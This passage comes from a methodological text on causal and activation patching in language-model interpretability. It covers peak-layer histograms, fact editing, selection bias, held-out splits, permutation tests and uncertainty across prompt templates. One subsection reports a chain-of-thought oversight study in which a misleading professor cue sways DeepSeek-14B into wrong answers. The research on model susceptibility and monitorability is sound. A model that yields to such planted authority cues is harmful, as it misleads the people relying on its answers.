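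Earlier researchers had focused on GPT-J's early MLPs because of averaged maps. ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for rewriting a single fact, edits GPT-J's layer 6 by default. Hase and colleagues give layers 4 to 9 as the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. For many of the 652 facts, the peak was outside that range, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

The early group is less surprising than it looks because each peak comes from restoring a window of five layers. A peak at layer 3 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, which overlap with the range from 4 to 9, while a peak at layer 16 comes from restoring layers 14 to 18, which are outside that range. The late group is therefore better evidence that facts differ, although the maximum over tokens doesn't show whether those peaks are at the subject or later in the prompt.

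Windows also distort the ends of the histogram. A five-layer window centred on layer 1 would extend two layers below the bottom of the model, so the patch restores only three layers. Restoring more layers usually recovers more, which favours layer 3 over layers 1 and 2. Hase and colleagues saw this effect when they varied the window size. Peaks clustered at layers 5 and 24 with ten-layer windows, and moved towards layers 1 and 28 with smaller ones. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* avoids the problem by patching only complete windows, of two or four layers, and plotting each at the depth of its centre.

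Hase and colleagues called a fact's effects concentrated if at most three layers besides the peak reached half the peak's height. Only 74 of the 652 facts (11%) qualified, but the test is hard to pass because each effect is measured over a window of five layers. If one MLP in the middle of the model carried a fact alone, all five windows containing it would show the same effect. Four layers besides the peak would then reach half its height, one more than the test allows.

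Some of the spread may also come from wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced several phrasings of the same fact in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" peaked at layer 16, "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" at layer 12, and a third phrasing at layer 20. For the Space Needle, three phrasings peaked at layers 18, 14 and 14. These are a few hand-picked cases, and Benz and colleagues call for a deeper investigation. But if rewording can move the peak for one fact by eight layers, a histogram needs several phrasings of each fact, not just one, to show how much the facts themselves differ.

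### Peak location and editing success

Hase and colleagues then tested whether a fact's own tracing results predict where to edit it. For each fact, they used ROME to make the model give a false answer, such as placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They repeated the edit at layer 6 and eight other layers from 1 to 28. The rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

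At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. A regression on layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect at that layer raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. If edits at layer 28 score near 0 and all others near 0.98, that difference alone would explain about 95% of the variance, given the prediction error that the paper reports. That leaves about 5% for tracing to explain, and the 0.1 points it added are roughly 2% of that remainder.

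Hase and colleagues also scored the edits on paraphrases of the prompt, which is a fairer test because that score is less saturated. The layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 points. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Tracing's largest gain for the rewrite score was 3.2 points, about 9% of the remaining variance, when the edit used the same noisy prompts as tracing. The negative result therefore doesn't depend on the ceiling, though the "0.1%" figure overstates it.

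The result is evidence against choosing an edit layer from a fact's peak, but it doesn't show that peaks fail to indicate where the model carries information. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, and suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up in other layers.

Later work supports separating the two questions. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model in which 16 of 1,024 attention heads seemed to encode truthfulness. An optimised edit at those heads made answers about as truthful as tuning the weights across the model did. Optimised edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and edits at five of them matched the full tuning. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a location is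 special, and by the same reasoning, a successful edit elsewhere is weak evidence that the location isn't special.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared each query's best editing layer with the best fixed layer for a whole data set. The best layer can differ between queries, but a fixed layer usually did almost as well. In GPT-2 XL, the per-query best layers averaged 1.0000 on one data set and the fixed layer averaged 0.9993. On the hardest data set, the averages were 0.890 and 0.826, and the layer selected by causal tracing averaged only 0.689. When the scores are as close as 1.0000 and 0.9993, the fixed layer must be as good as the best one for nearly every query, so a histogram of best layers would mostly show how the code breaks ties.

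Averaged tracing and editing curves sometimes agree better. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing scores with editing success across layers in two models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where editing kept working in layers with low tracing scores. Because both curves are averages, even the 0.98 correlation doesn't show that a fact whose tracing score peaks in a late layer is best edited in a late layer.

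### Good news and bad news at different depths

In *Negative Before Positive*, the histogram of peak layers is the central evidence. Its author, Sohan Venkatesh, wrote 100 prompt pairs for good news and 100 for bad news. One clean good-news prompt is "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", and its bad-news counterpart reports a rejection instead. Both are paired with the same neutral corrupted prompt about receiving an email. The score is the average log-probability of words like "congratulations" minus that of words like "sorry" and "noted". Venkatesh patched the residual stream layer by layer in three models with 16, 28 and 36 layers, and recorded the peak layer for each pair.

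Prompts with good news peaked at 53–66% of the models' depth and those with bad news at 14–27%. A one-sided Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the rank order of two sets of values, gave p-values below 10⁻⁹ in all three models. Dividing U by the 10,000 possible pairings of a good-news prompt with a bad-news prompt gives the share of pairings in which the good-news prompt peaked later, with ties counting half. The shares were 78%, 81% and 75%, where 50% would mean no difference. The distributions clearly differ but overlap considerably. In the largest model, the difference was not significant for prompts about careers (p = 0.069).

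The paper defines the top layer as the one with the "maximum patch effect", and the patch effect as the change in the score. It doesn't state whether the maximum is over signed or absolute changes. This matters because a successful bad-news patch lowers the score. Take an invented model that processes both kinds of news identically, with gaps of 3.2 and −3.2:

| | Layer 2 | Layer 8 | Layer 14 | Signed maximum | Absolute maximum |
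|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news, change in score | −0.1 | +1.0 | +3.0 | Layer 14 | Layer 14 |
| Bad news, change in score | +0.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| Restoration, both | −0.03 | 0.31 | 0.94 | Layer 14 | Layer 14 |

With signed changes, the bad-news peak falls at layer 2, where the patch does almost nothing. The good-news peak then appears late and the bad-news peak early, the same pattern that the paper reports, even though this model has no such difference. Restoration avoids the problem because it divides a negative change by a negative gap, which gives a positive value.

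The rest of the paper doesn't settle which version Venkatesh used. The example heat maps have a signed colour scale, with brighter cells for larger positive changes, so a signed maximum is plausible. But larger maximum effects went with more negative gaps in the bad-news condition, as expected with absolute values. The paper also doesn't state which token positions the layer sweep replaced. If it replaced all of them, every layer would restore the full score and the choice of top layer would be arbitrary.

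Venkatesh then used the median top layer in each condition for steering, which means adding a direction to the model's states to change its output. The good-news direction, added at its layer, raised the score for 92–100% of neutral prompts. The bad-news direction, added at its much earlier layer, had a strongly inverted effect in the Llama model and a weak one in the two Qwen models. This might happen if bad news doesn't have its effect in the early layers, but steering is only indirect evidence about location. Publishing the restoration curves for both conditions would be a much better check.

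### Five requests and a misleading average

A single number is a poor summary of peak locations, as a small example from Wu, Wang and colleagues' study of tool calling shows. They took requests that need a tool, such as a question about the weather in Tokyo, and replaced the state at the last prompt token with the state from "Hello, how are you today?". They then measured how much the score of the original next token changed. In Gemma 3 4B (layers 0 to 33), the change peaked at layers 15, 16, 33, 33 and 33 for five requests.

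The mean peak layer is 26, but no request peaked within six layers of it. The median is 33, which doesn't reflect the two early peaks. The averaged curve doesn't show them either, because it rises from 3.4 at layer 15 to 10.7 at layer 33 without a local maximum. The two groups are visible only in the list of individual peak layers.

Even the list doesn't locate two mechanisms. We expect this kind of patch to have large effects at the last layer. A peak at layer 15 means the patch there changed the score even more than the last-layer patch did. This could reflect a real mid-layer site or just a disruption of the layers above. Wu, Wang and colleagues decline to interpret the maximum as the location of a mechanism, because replacing the whole state also replaces everything that earlier layers contributed.

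Most of the other peak layers in the same comparison come from a single pair of prompts per model. Qwen 3 1.7B peaks at 71% of its depth, while the other 11 instruction-tuned models peak at 89–98%. With only one pair, this difference could come from the model or from the request. In Gemma, a single request could have given a peak at layer 15 or layer 33, depending on which request was used.

### Ties and plateaus

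When patching works almost equally well at several layers, tiny differences decide the peak location. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) patches clean states into runs on perturbed prompts and reports a "peak" for Phi-3.5 that spans layers 1 to 8. In Qwen2.5-14B, patching recovers 73.1% of failed examples in the early third of the layers, 71.1% in the middle third and 42.3% in the late third. With 84 prompt pairs, the 2-point difference between the early and middle thirds amounts to less than two pairs, so only the drop in the late third is clear.

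Near-ties between distant layers are more misleading, because they can make one group of prompts look like two. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies how wrong labels in a model's prompt examples override the answer it would otherwise give. In the 16-layer Pythia-1B, restoring the attention output recovers 47.8% of the effect at layer 7, 42.4% at layer 11, 25.9% at layer 10, and less than 11% at every other layer.

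If the difference in restoration between layers 7 and 11 were normally distributed across items with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, layer 7 would have the higher restoration in 61% of items and layer 11 in 39%. The histogram of peak layers would have two separate bars, even though every item might use both layers. Plotting each item's restoration at layer 7 against its restoration at layer 11 would help show whether there are two kinds of item. Two kinds would form two clusters, each high on one axis and low on the other, while one kind would form a single cloud.

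A simple remedy is to report every layer within a tolerance of the peak:

Lᵢ = { ℓ : Rᵢ(ℓ) ≥ maxₖ Rᵢ(k) − δ }

If a prompt's restorations at layers 10 to 14 are 0.78, 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.55, and all other layers are lower, the peak is layer 12, but the set of layers within a tolerance of δ = 0.03 of the peak value is layers 10 to 13. The researcher should choose the tolerance before looking at the histogram and make it at least as large as the changes between repeated runs. The plot then shows, for each layer, the share of prompts whose set includes it. If layer 12 is the peak for 25% of prompts but is in the set for 90%, the prompts share a plateau and the spread of peaks is mostly noise. If no layer is in the set for more than 40% of prompts, the prompts differ in which layers restore the most.

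A range of fixed width is less informative. *Moir* (2026), which presents a method for editing facts, averages tracing results over 100 prompts per model, lists one peak layer, and edits the six neighbouring layers with the largest total effect. This is reasonable for choosing what to edit, but the range would contain six layers whether the effect covered two layers or twenty.

Like the 90% rule of Rahimimovassagh and colleagues, the layer at which restoration first crosses a fixed threshold suits curves that rise and then stay high. Nadaf reports where patching first restores half of the correct answers, and compares those layers with the best ones for adding the function vector:

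| Model | First crosses 0.5 | Mean best layer for adding the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 12–18 | 11.4 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 24–32 | 11.5 |
| Gemma, both versions | 22–36 | 21.3 |
| Mistral | 14–22 | 13.2 |

Nadaf interprets this as a match, but in the instruction-tuned Llama the ranges are at least 12 layers apart. In the other models, the best layer for adding the vector is just before the crossings begin. The crossings span up to 15 layers, a spread that a single average would not have shown.

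For threshold crossings, the useful number at a subject token is the last layer above the threshold, because restoration there often starts high and falls with depth. Some prompts never reach the threshold, and the paper has to report how many, because dropping them without saying so leaves only the prompts where patching worked.

Resampling tests how stable the averaged peak is. The researcher draws a new set of prompts from the original ones with replacement, or draws whole templates if prompts share them, then averages the maps and records which layer has the highest average. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how often each layer is the averaged peak, which can differ from how often it is the peak in individual prompts. With the assumed spread for Pythia-1B and 100 items, layer 7 would have the higher average in more than 99% of resamples, though it has the higher value in only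 61% of individual items. With 25 items, it would have the higher average in about 91% of resamples. If the same layer is the averaged peak in a large share of resamples, it would probably also be the averaged peak in another sample of similar prompts, even if many of those prompts peak elsewhere.

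## Testing a selected cell on prompts that did not select it

Resampling can show that the same layer would probably be selected again. But every resample reuses the prompts used to select the layer, so resampling can't show how much patching the layer restores on other prompts. Measuring that requires held-out prompts, which played no part in the selection.

### Splitting the prompts

The basic procedure has four steps:

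1. Divide the prompts into two parts before looking at any map. Prompts that share a template go into the same part.
2. Average the maps of the first part and choose a cell. Settle everything else that the maps might influence, such as the token role, the size of a window and the choice between mean and median.
3. Patch that one cell in the prompts of the second part.
4. Report the cell's mean restoration in both parts, and the drop from the first to the second.

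The second mean has no selection bias, because the prompts in the second part were not used to choose the cell. Searching 480 cells on 50 prompts takes 24,000 patched runs, while testing one cell on 500 more prompts takes only 500, so it usually makes sense to search on a few dozen prompts and test on several hundred.

If prompts are scarce, the researcher can rotate the parts, which statisticians call cross-fitting. Suppose there are four equal parts and two candidate cells. Cell A has mean restorations of 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.40 in the four parts, and cell B has 0.30, 0.38, 0.50 and 0.38. Each part takes one turn as the test:

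| Part left out | Cell A, other parts | Cell B, other parts | Chosen cell | Chosen cell, part left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.42 | B | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | A | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.35 | A | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.39 | A | 0.40 |

The chosen cells average 0.41 on the prompts used to select them and 0.35 on the others. The 0.35 describes the whole procedure of searching for a cell and then patching it. It isn't the value of cell A or cell B, so the paper also has to report how often the search chose each cell.

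If rotation selects the same cell every time, the average over the parts left out is that cell's mean over all the prompts, which is the original peak of the mean map. The drop is then exactly zero by arithmetic, whatever the data. A stable winner is a good sign, but only new prompts can provide an independent measurement.

### Splits that leave the bias in place

Neuroscientists met this problem before interpretability researchers. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in around 100,000 small volumes of the brain, called voxels, and researchers often select the most responsive ones to analyse. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against "double dipping", or using the same data to select voxels and to analyse them when the result depends on the selection. They checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading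 journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 (42%). They couldn't tell in another 20. Some of the distortions may be small, and some of the papers' main claims may not depend on them, so they didn't conclude that those claims were wrong.

In one demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels using all their scans of people judging pictures, and only then divided the scans into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier identified both the kind of picture and the task with more than 90% accuracy, but random numbers in place of the scans gave equivalent results. When they selected voxels without the test half, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of picture fell to about 75% and remained significantly above chance. A patching study makes the same mistake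 if it selects its best layer using all the prompts and then reports that layer's mean on a "test set" drawn from those same prompts.

A less obvious mistake is to choose the layers on other prompts but the position on the test prompt. The researcher picks a few promising layers, moves to a new prompt, and records the highest restoration at any position in those layers. Because the cell is still chosen separately on each test prompt, the result is a mean of per-prompt peaks and can't be lower than the mean at any fixed cell in those layers. With six layers, 24 positions, independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 and no real effects, the expected peak over all 144 cells is 0.26. It falls to 0.24 if the researcher first narrows the search to three layers on other prompts, and to 0.19 with one layer. Most of the bias remains because it comes from searching within the test prompt. To remove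 it, the researcher has to fix both the layer and the position before the test.

Grouping prompts can be circular too. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who divide neurons by their activity before a treatment and then find that the least active ones become more active. The same problem arises in patching if we sort prompts by peak layer and plot a mean curve for each group. With 24 layers of the same pure noise, each group's curve would reach about 0.19 at the layer that defines the group and stay just below zero elsewhere, which would look like clear evidence of 24 mechanisms. Assigning each fact to a group using one phrasing and plotting the curve from another avoids this circularity.

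### An authority cue without a stable site

A localisation from November 2026 failed when the researchers tested it on held-out prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Sichao Li and colleagues studied how DeepSeek-14B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, responds to misleading appeals to authority. They added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a Stanford professor believes a particular wrong answer is correct. In one case, the model correctly linked Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem to pilgrimages, but it switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when the added sentence favoured that answer.

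The model chose the professor's answer on 112 of 398 questions. On 48 of these, it had answered correctly without the cue, so the cue plausibly caused those errors. The main search used 33 changed cases and 33 matched controls, in which the model kept its correct answer despite the cue. It excluded outputs that had reached the length limit.

The clean run was the question without the cue, and the corrupted run was the question with it. The score was the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the professor's answer. Li and colleagues clipped each restoration to the range from 0 to 1. They then compared the two groups:

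contrast = mean restoration in changed cases − mean restoration in controls

A positive contrast means restoring a state undoes more of the cue's effect in the cases where the cue changed the answer. The scan covered 144 cells (six layers by the last 24 token positions) and produced a positive contrast at the selected site. The researchers then patched all the sites the scan had picked at once, and the contrast was negative. In the held-out test, they chose sites using all but one fold of the changed cases, then measured the contrast on that fold and its controls. This contrast was also negative.

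The highest contrast in the scan would usually be positive even without a real site. If restorations vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between the means of two groups of 33 has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/33) = 0.07. The highest of 144 independent differences would then average about 0.19 if the groups had the same true mean in every cell. Correlation between neighbouring cells would lower this average, but the highest contrast would still usually be positive.

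Li and colleagues ran seven tests, and only the scan had a positive contrast. One of the other tests held out only the choice of candidate layers, so it kept most of the bias described above. The same search ran on the controls, so some of this bias should cancel in the contrast, but it cancels fully only if the restorations are equally noisy in both groups, which is unlikely here.

The problem is the gap. In a changed case, the cue reverses the model's preference, so the gap tends to be large. In a control, the model prefers the correct answer in both runs, so the gap is often small and can even be negative. Consider two invented cases:

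| | Gap | Recovered amount | Restoration before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed case | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Control | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The patch moves the changed case four times as far, yet the contrast is −0.5. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the groups' gaps differ and that clipping creates ceiling effects, so they don't take the negative contrasts as evidence that the mechanism is weaker in changed cases. The comparison would have been easier to interpret if they had reported the recovered amounts in logits alongside the restorations.

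The contrast is also a demanding test of localisation, because it could miss a site that carries the cue but has no selective effect. Suppose one state carried the professor's opinion in every prompt, and the model then resisted that opinion in half of them. Restoring the state could undo the same share of the cue's effect in both groups, which would make the contrast zero. The contrast still suits Li and colleagues' question, because they wanted a site with a selective effect.

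The paper does not conclude from the negative result that no compact mechanism exists. The model's susceptibility to authority may be distributed and dependent on context, or the methods may be too limited to find the mechanism. The scan also covered only the last 24 tokens of the input, which come after the written reasoning. The professor's opinion comes before the question, so the scan couldn't have found a site there.

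### Selections that held up

*In-Context Fixation* is a more successful case. Ming Liu gave Pythia-1B eight examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog, and the model answered "cat". The clean prompt had the same question with balanced labels. Liu restored together the final-token attention outputs in layers 7, 10 and 11, which had the highest individual recoveries. On average, this raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the clean run.

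To check whether other layers would do as well, Liu patched all 560 possible sets of three out of 16 layers. The sets recovered 18.0% of the gap on average, and only about eight (1.4%) recovered more than 80%. The chosen set came second with 113.5%, behind layers 7, 8 and 11 with 125.4%. The ten best sets all included layer 7. Layer 7 isn't enough for a high recovery, since most of the 105 sets that include it recovered less than 80%, but the search supports layer 7 more firmly than it supports any particular pair of other layers.

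Liu then ran four-fold cross-validation over 20 random orderings of the examples, with five orderings in each fold. Mean recovery was 102.9% (range 95.3% to 116.8%). One fold shared orderings with the search. The other three recovered 95.3%, 95.3% and 104.1%, and their mean of 98.2% is the better held-out figure. It is about 15 percentage points below the 113.5% in the search. Some of this drop may be selection bias and some may be chance, because the three clean folds differ by 9 points. Either way, recovering 98% on new orderings with three layers is a robust result for this task.

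However, the folds differ only in the order of the same eight examples, so the test shows that the result doesn't depend on a lucky ordering, but not that it would hold for other examples or labels. Any held-out result is evidence of generalization only across the ways in which the two parts of the data differ.

*Deneb-Vritra* has a more demanding split. Khan and colleagues at Intel studied Laya, a model that chooses between options, each with a short name and a description. Every option has a marker token from which the model computes the option's score. In the corrupted run, the researchers moved each name to another option's description, and Laya often followed the name. They chose components on two sets of options, company departments and topics, and held out two others, hardware failures and sentiments. Each side had 160 questions. The table gives the mean restoration at the markers,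 alongside fuller results for the name tokens discussed earlier:

| | Layer 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers, selection | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Markers, held-out | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Names, selection | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Names, held-out | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

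At the markers, restoration first exceeds 0.5 at layer 16 on both the selection and held-out questions. But at that layer it falls from 0.90 on the selection questions to 0.70 on the held-out questions, where it doesn't reach 0.9 until layer 19.

The results at the name tokens suggest that something other than selection bias explains this drop. At layers 16 and 17, restoring the names works better on the held-out questions than on the selection questions, and selection bias wouldn't produce an increase. Both differences would make sense if information from the names finished reaching the markers slightly later for hardware failures and sentiments. Khan and colleagues repeated the marker patching on five versions of the model, and in all ten comparisons the held-out questions reached the 0.5 and 0.9 thresholds at the same layer as the selection questions or later. The five versions are closely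 related, so the ten comparisons aren't independent. A drop on held-out prompts can be a real difference between kinds of prompt, so it helps to look at the whole curve before calling it bias.

A separate intervention supports the location. Blocking attention from each marker to its own name in layers 14 to 17 reduced the share of questions on which the model followed the name from 58.8% to 13.1% on the selection side and from 75.0% to 19.4% on the held-out side. The relative reduction was nearly as large on the held-out side (74%) as on the selection side (78%).

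Single attention heads did less well. Khan and colleagues ranked all 448 heads on 80 selection questions and disabled the top ten. On the held-out questions, this lowered the rate of following the name from 75.0% to 66.9%, while disabling ten random heads lowered it to 73.6%. The ranking therefore carried over, but the effect was small. The random heads serve as a control for how much of the 8-point fall could come from damaging any ten heads.

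Khan and colleagues also wrote down twelve predictions before the experiments, and nine failed. They had expected the markers to read names in the first eight layers, but blocking attention there changed the rate by at most 0.6 points. One of the three correct predictions was that the markers would restore half of the score between layers 10 and 16. Predicting a location, like splitting the data, means that the location is tested on data that weren't used to choose it.

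### A permutation test for the peak

A split measures how large an effect is at a chosen cell, while a permutation test can show whether the highest cell in a map is higher than chance would explain. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (Nichols and Holmes, 2002) made this method accessible to brain researchers, who face the same problem with many more cells. The test needs few assumptions and recombines maps the researcher already has.

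For patching, the test works best on pairs of maps. Each prompt has one map from the real patches and one from control patches, which insert a state without the relevant information. The steps are:

1. For each prompt, subtract the control map from the real map, cell by cell.
2. At each cell, divide the mean difference by its standard error, which gives a t-value. Record the highest t-value in the map.
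3. Pick a random subset of the prompts and reverse the sign of every value in their difference maps. Recompute the t-values and record the highest one, wherever it falls.
4. Repeat the third step several thousand times.
5. Count the repeats whose highest value is at least as high as the observed one, and calculate

p = (1 + count) / (1 + number of repeats)

With 5,000 repeats and a count of 12, p is 13 / 5,001, or 0.0026. Adding one to both numbers counts the original arrangement among the possible ones, so p can never be zero.

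The third step reverses whole maps because reversing cells separately would destroy the correlation between neighbouring cells. If ten layers rise together by chance in the data, they also rise together in the permuted maps, so a misleading bright band appears in the comparison as well. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, a study of memory replay in the brain, also reverses each participant's whole curve over time.

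Recording the maximum accounts for the search across cells. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains that, in brain images, at least one false positive occurs if and only if the highest value exceeds the threshold. A threshold that the maximum passes in only 5% of permutations therefore limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) adds that recording a lower value, such as the second highest, could miss another voxel that passed the threshold. The same threshold applies to every cell, so the researcher can report all the cells that pass it, not just the peak.

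Using t-values prevents the noisiest cells from dominating the maxima. With few prompts, the standard errors are unreliable, and a cell can have the largest t-value because its standard error happens to be small. Nichols and Holmes recommend averaging the variance over neighbouring locations then. The researcher also has to exclude guaranteed cells, because if restoration is exactly 1 in every prompt and a control patch always gives the same value, the standard error is zero and the t-value is infinite.

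Without the control maps, the test's null hypothesis is that the average restoration is zero in every cell. This is unhelpful because almost any patch changes the output a little, so with enough prompts the test will reject the hypothesis for much of the map. In the five-prompt table in the section on means and medians, every restoration is positive. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign signs to the five maps, and only the original assignment gives a highest mean of 0.42, so the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. Patching does have some effect in this example, but cells A and B tie for the peak and neither restores the behaviour in most prompts.

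A better null hypothesis for patching is that the clean state restores no more than a control state would. The control must differ from the real patch only in the relevant information. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the control could be the state from a prompt about the Acropolis. That state would probably lower the score for "Rome", which raises the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" without adding anything about Paris. If the real patch restores 0.5 and the control restores 0.3, only 0.2 is specific to the Eiffel Tower. A random change of the same size is easier to produce, but it may disturb the model in ways that real states don't.

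Control maps also make the sign reversal easier to justify. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) covers errors that are exchangeable, symmetric or both. Plain restorations are often asymmetric, especially when some gaps are small. But if the real and control patches are interchangeable, swapping their labels turns a difference of 0.2 into −0.2, so the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis.

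To compare two groups of prompts, the researcher shuffles the group labels instead. *Microscale organization and separability of upper extremity representations* did this 5,000 times with recordings of movement and rest, taking the maximum over all electrodes each time. In a design like that of Li and colleagues, where each changed case has a matched control, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs. Even then, the test could reject the null hypothesis merely because the two groups have different gaps.

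A percentile among a model's own components shows whether an effect is unusually large, but not what chance alone would produce. In *In-Context Fixation*, layers 7, 10 and 11 are at the 99.8th percentile of all 560 sets of three layers, but the other 559 sets also have real effects, so they aren't a chance baseline.

The permutation test doesn't correct the peak value, which remains too high on average. It also doesn't test localisation, since a hundred cells may all pass the threshold. To test localisation, the researcher can choose the two best separate sites on some prompts and measure the difference between them on different prompts.

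A significant peak doesn't guarantee that later comparisons at that cell are unbiased either. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They found the region by comparing A with D, correcting properly for the number of voxels, and then compared A with B inside it. Although there was no true difference between A and B, they found a significant one at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations. Researchers would make the same error in a patching study if they chose a cell for its high restoration on good-news prompts and then reported that it matters more for good news than for bad.

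### Correcting the peak without a split

Economists have studied how to correct the estimate for a winner when there are too few data to split. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) consider a trial of several policies in which the best performer looks better than it is. They accept that splitting the data gives valid results, but note that it makes the choice of winner less stable and leaves only part of the data for the estimate.

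Their alternative calculates what the winner's score means given that it won. Suppose that cell A has a mean restoration of x₁ = 0.42 and the runner-up has x₂ = 0.40, each with a standard error of s = 0.06, and that the errors are independent. If A had scored below 0.40, it wouldn't have been selected, so its score comes from a normal distribution with everything below 0.40 cut off. For a true value μ, the probability that a winning score is 0.42 or higher is

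[1 − Φ((0.42 − μ) / 0.06)] / [1 − Φ((0.40 − μ) / 0.06)]

The corrected estimate is 0.31, the value of μ at which this probability is one half (numerator 0.033, denominator 0.067). If the runner-up had scored only 0.20, the correction would be negligible and the estimate would stay at 0.42.

The confidence interval comes from setting the same probability to 0.025 and 0.975. With the runner-up at 0.40, it runs from about −0.25 to 0.52, whereas the ordinary interval runs from 0.30 to 0.54. When two cells nearly tie, their scores contain little information about the winner's true value once the calculation allows for the selection. *Valuing Winners* notes that such intervals can be infinitely long.

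Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid method, which first computes an interval wide enough to hold for all the candidates at once, then uses that interval to limit the length of the conditional one. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that the hybrid method divides its permitted error between the two intervals, so it doesn't quite return to the ordinary interval even when the winner is obvious.

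When Andrews and colleagues used these corrections to reanalyse an experiment on charitable giving, the corrected estimates for the best treatment fell below the lower end of the ordinary confidence intervals. In patching, the corrections are most useful for published maps whose prompts or model are no longer available. They require the standard error of every cell and the correlations between cells, which papers seldom report. So a researcher who can still run the model will usually learn more by patching the selected cell on a few hundred new prompts.

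## Estimating uncertainty across prompts and templates

Testing a selected cell on new prompts removes the selection bias from its mean restoration, but the mean still depends on which prompts the researcher wrote. Papers usually show this uncertainty with an error bar, and the usual formula treats all prompts as independent. Prompts from the same template aren't independent, so the error bar can easily be several times too small.

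### Prompts, templates and corruptions

Restoration at a cell varies for at least three reasons. Prompts from the same template have different words in the slots, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" might give 0.6 and "The Brandenburg Gate is in" 0.4. Changing the template can raise or lower the values for all the landmarks together. The corrupted prompt also matters, so the Eiffel Tower patched against the Colosseum may not give the same value as the Eiffel Tower patched against Big Ben.

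A researcher can only separate these sources by varying each of them, and many data sets hold one fixed. For example, Wu and colleagues use the date-range task described earlier, known as greater-than. The starting year varies across the clean prompts but is 1301 in every corrupted prompt. Adding more clean prompts therefore can't show how much the effects depend on the choice of 1301.

Similar corrupted prompts can be treated as samples, so it makes sense to patch each clean prompt against several of them and average the results. But swapped tokens and random noise test different properties of the model, as do weak and strong noise, and an average across them measures none of those properties. Méloux and colleagues varied the noise amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and extracted circuits at each level. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and their overlap was most erratic at around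 0.2. They recommend reporting results across a range of amplitudes instead of at a single setting.

### Spread and standard error

The standard deviation (SD) describes how much restorations differ between prompts. The standard error describes how far the sample mean is likely to be from the true mean. For n independent prompts, the standard error is SD / √n, so it shrinks as n grows. More prompts also make the estimate of the SD more accurate, but not smaller.

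Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects for the edges of GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, on the greater-than and indirect-object tasks. The SD of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. They correctly conclude that an edge's importance depends heavily on the prompt. But the mean effect can still be estimated precisely, because with 100 independent prompts its standard error would be 0.5 / √100, or only 5% of the mean.

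Fast approximations make the average harder to estimate. With edge attribution patching, a simpler relative of EAP-IG, the SD across prompts often exceeded the mean. If the two are equal, reducing the standard error to 5% of the mean takes 400 prompts, compared with 100 when the SD is half the mean. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, which they usually aren't.

### Five templates of forty prompts

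Suppose a study has five templates with 40 prompts each, and the mean restoration at a cell is 0.50. Each restoration is the sum of three parts:

restoration = overall mean + template effect + prompt effect

Let the template effects have an SD of 0.15 and the prompt effects an SD of 0.20. The variances add up, so the SD over all prompts is √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.25. Treating the 200 prompts as independent gives a standard error of

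0.25 / √200 = 0.018

and a 95% interval of 0.50 ± 0.035. But the sample contains only five template effects, and all 40 prompts of a template share the same one. Dividing each variance by the number of independent values behind it gives

√(0.15² / 5 + 0.20² / 200) = √(0.0045 + 0.0002) = 0.069

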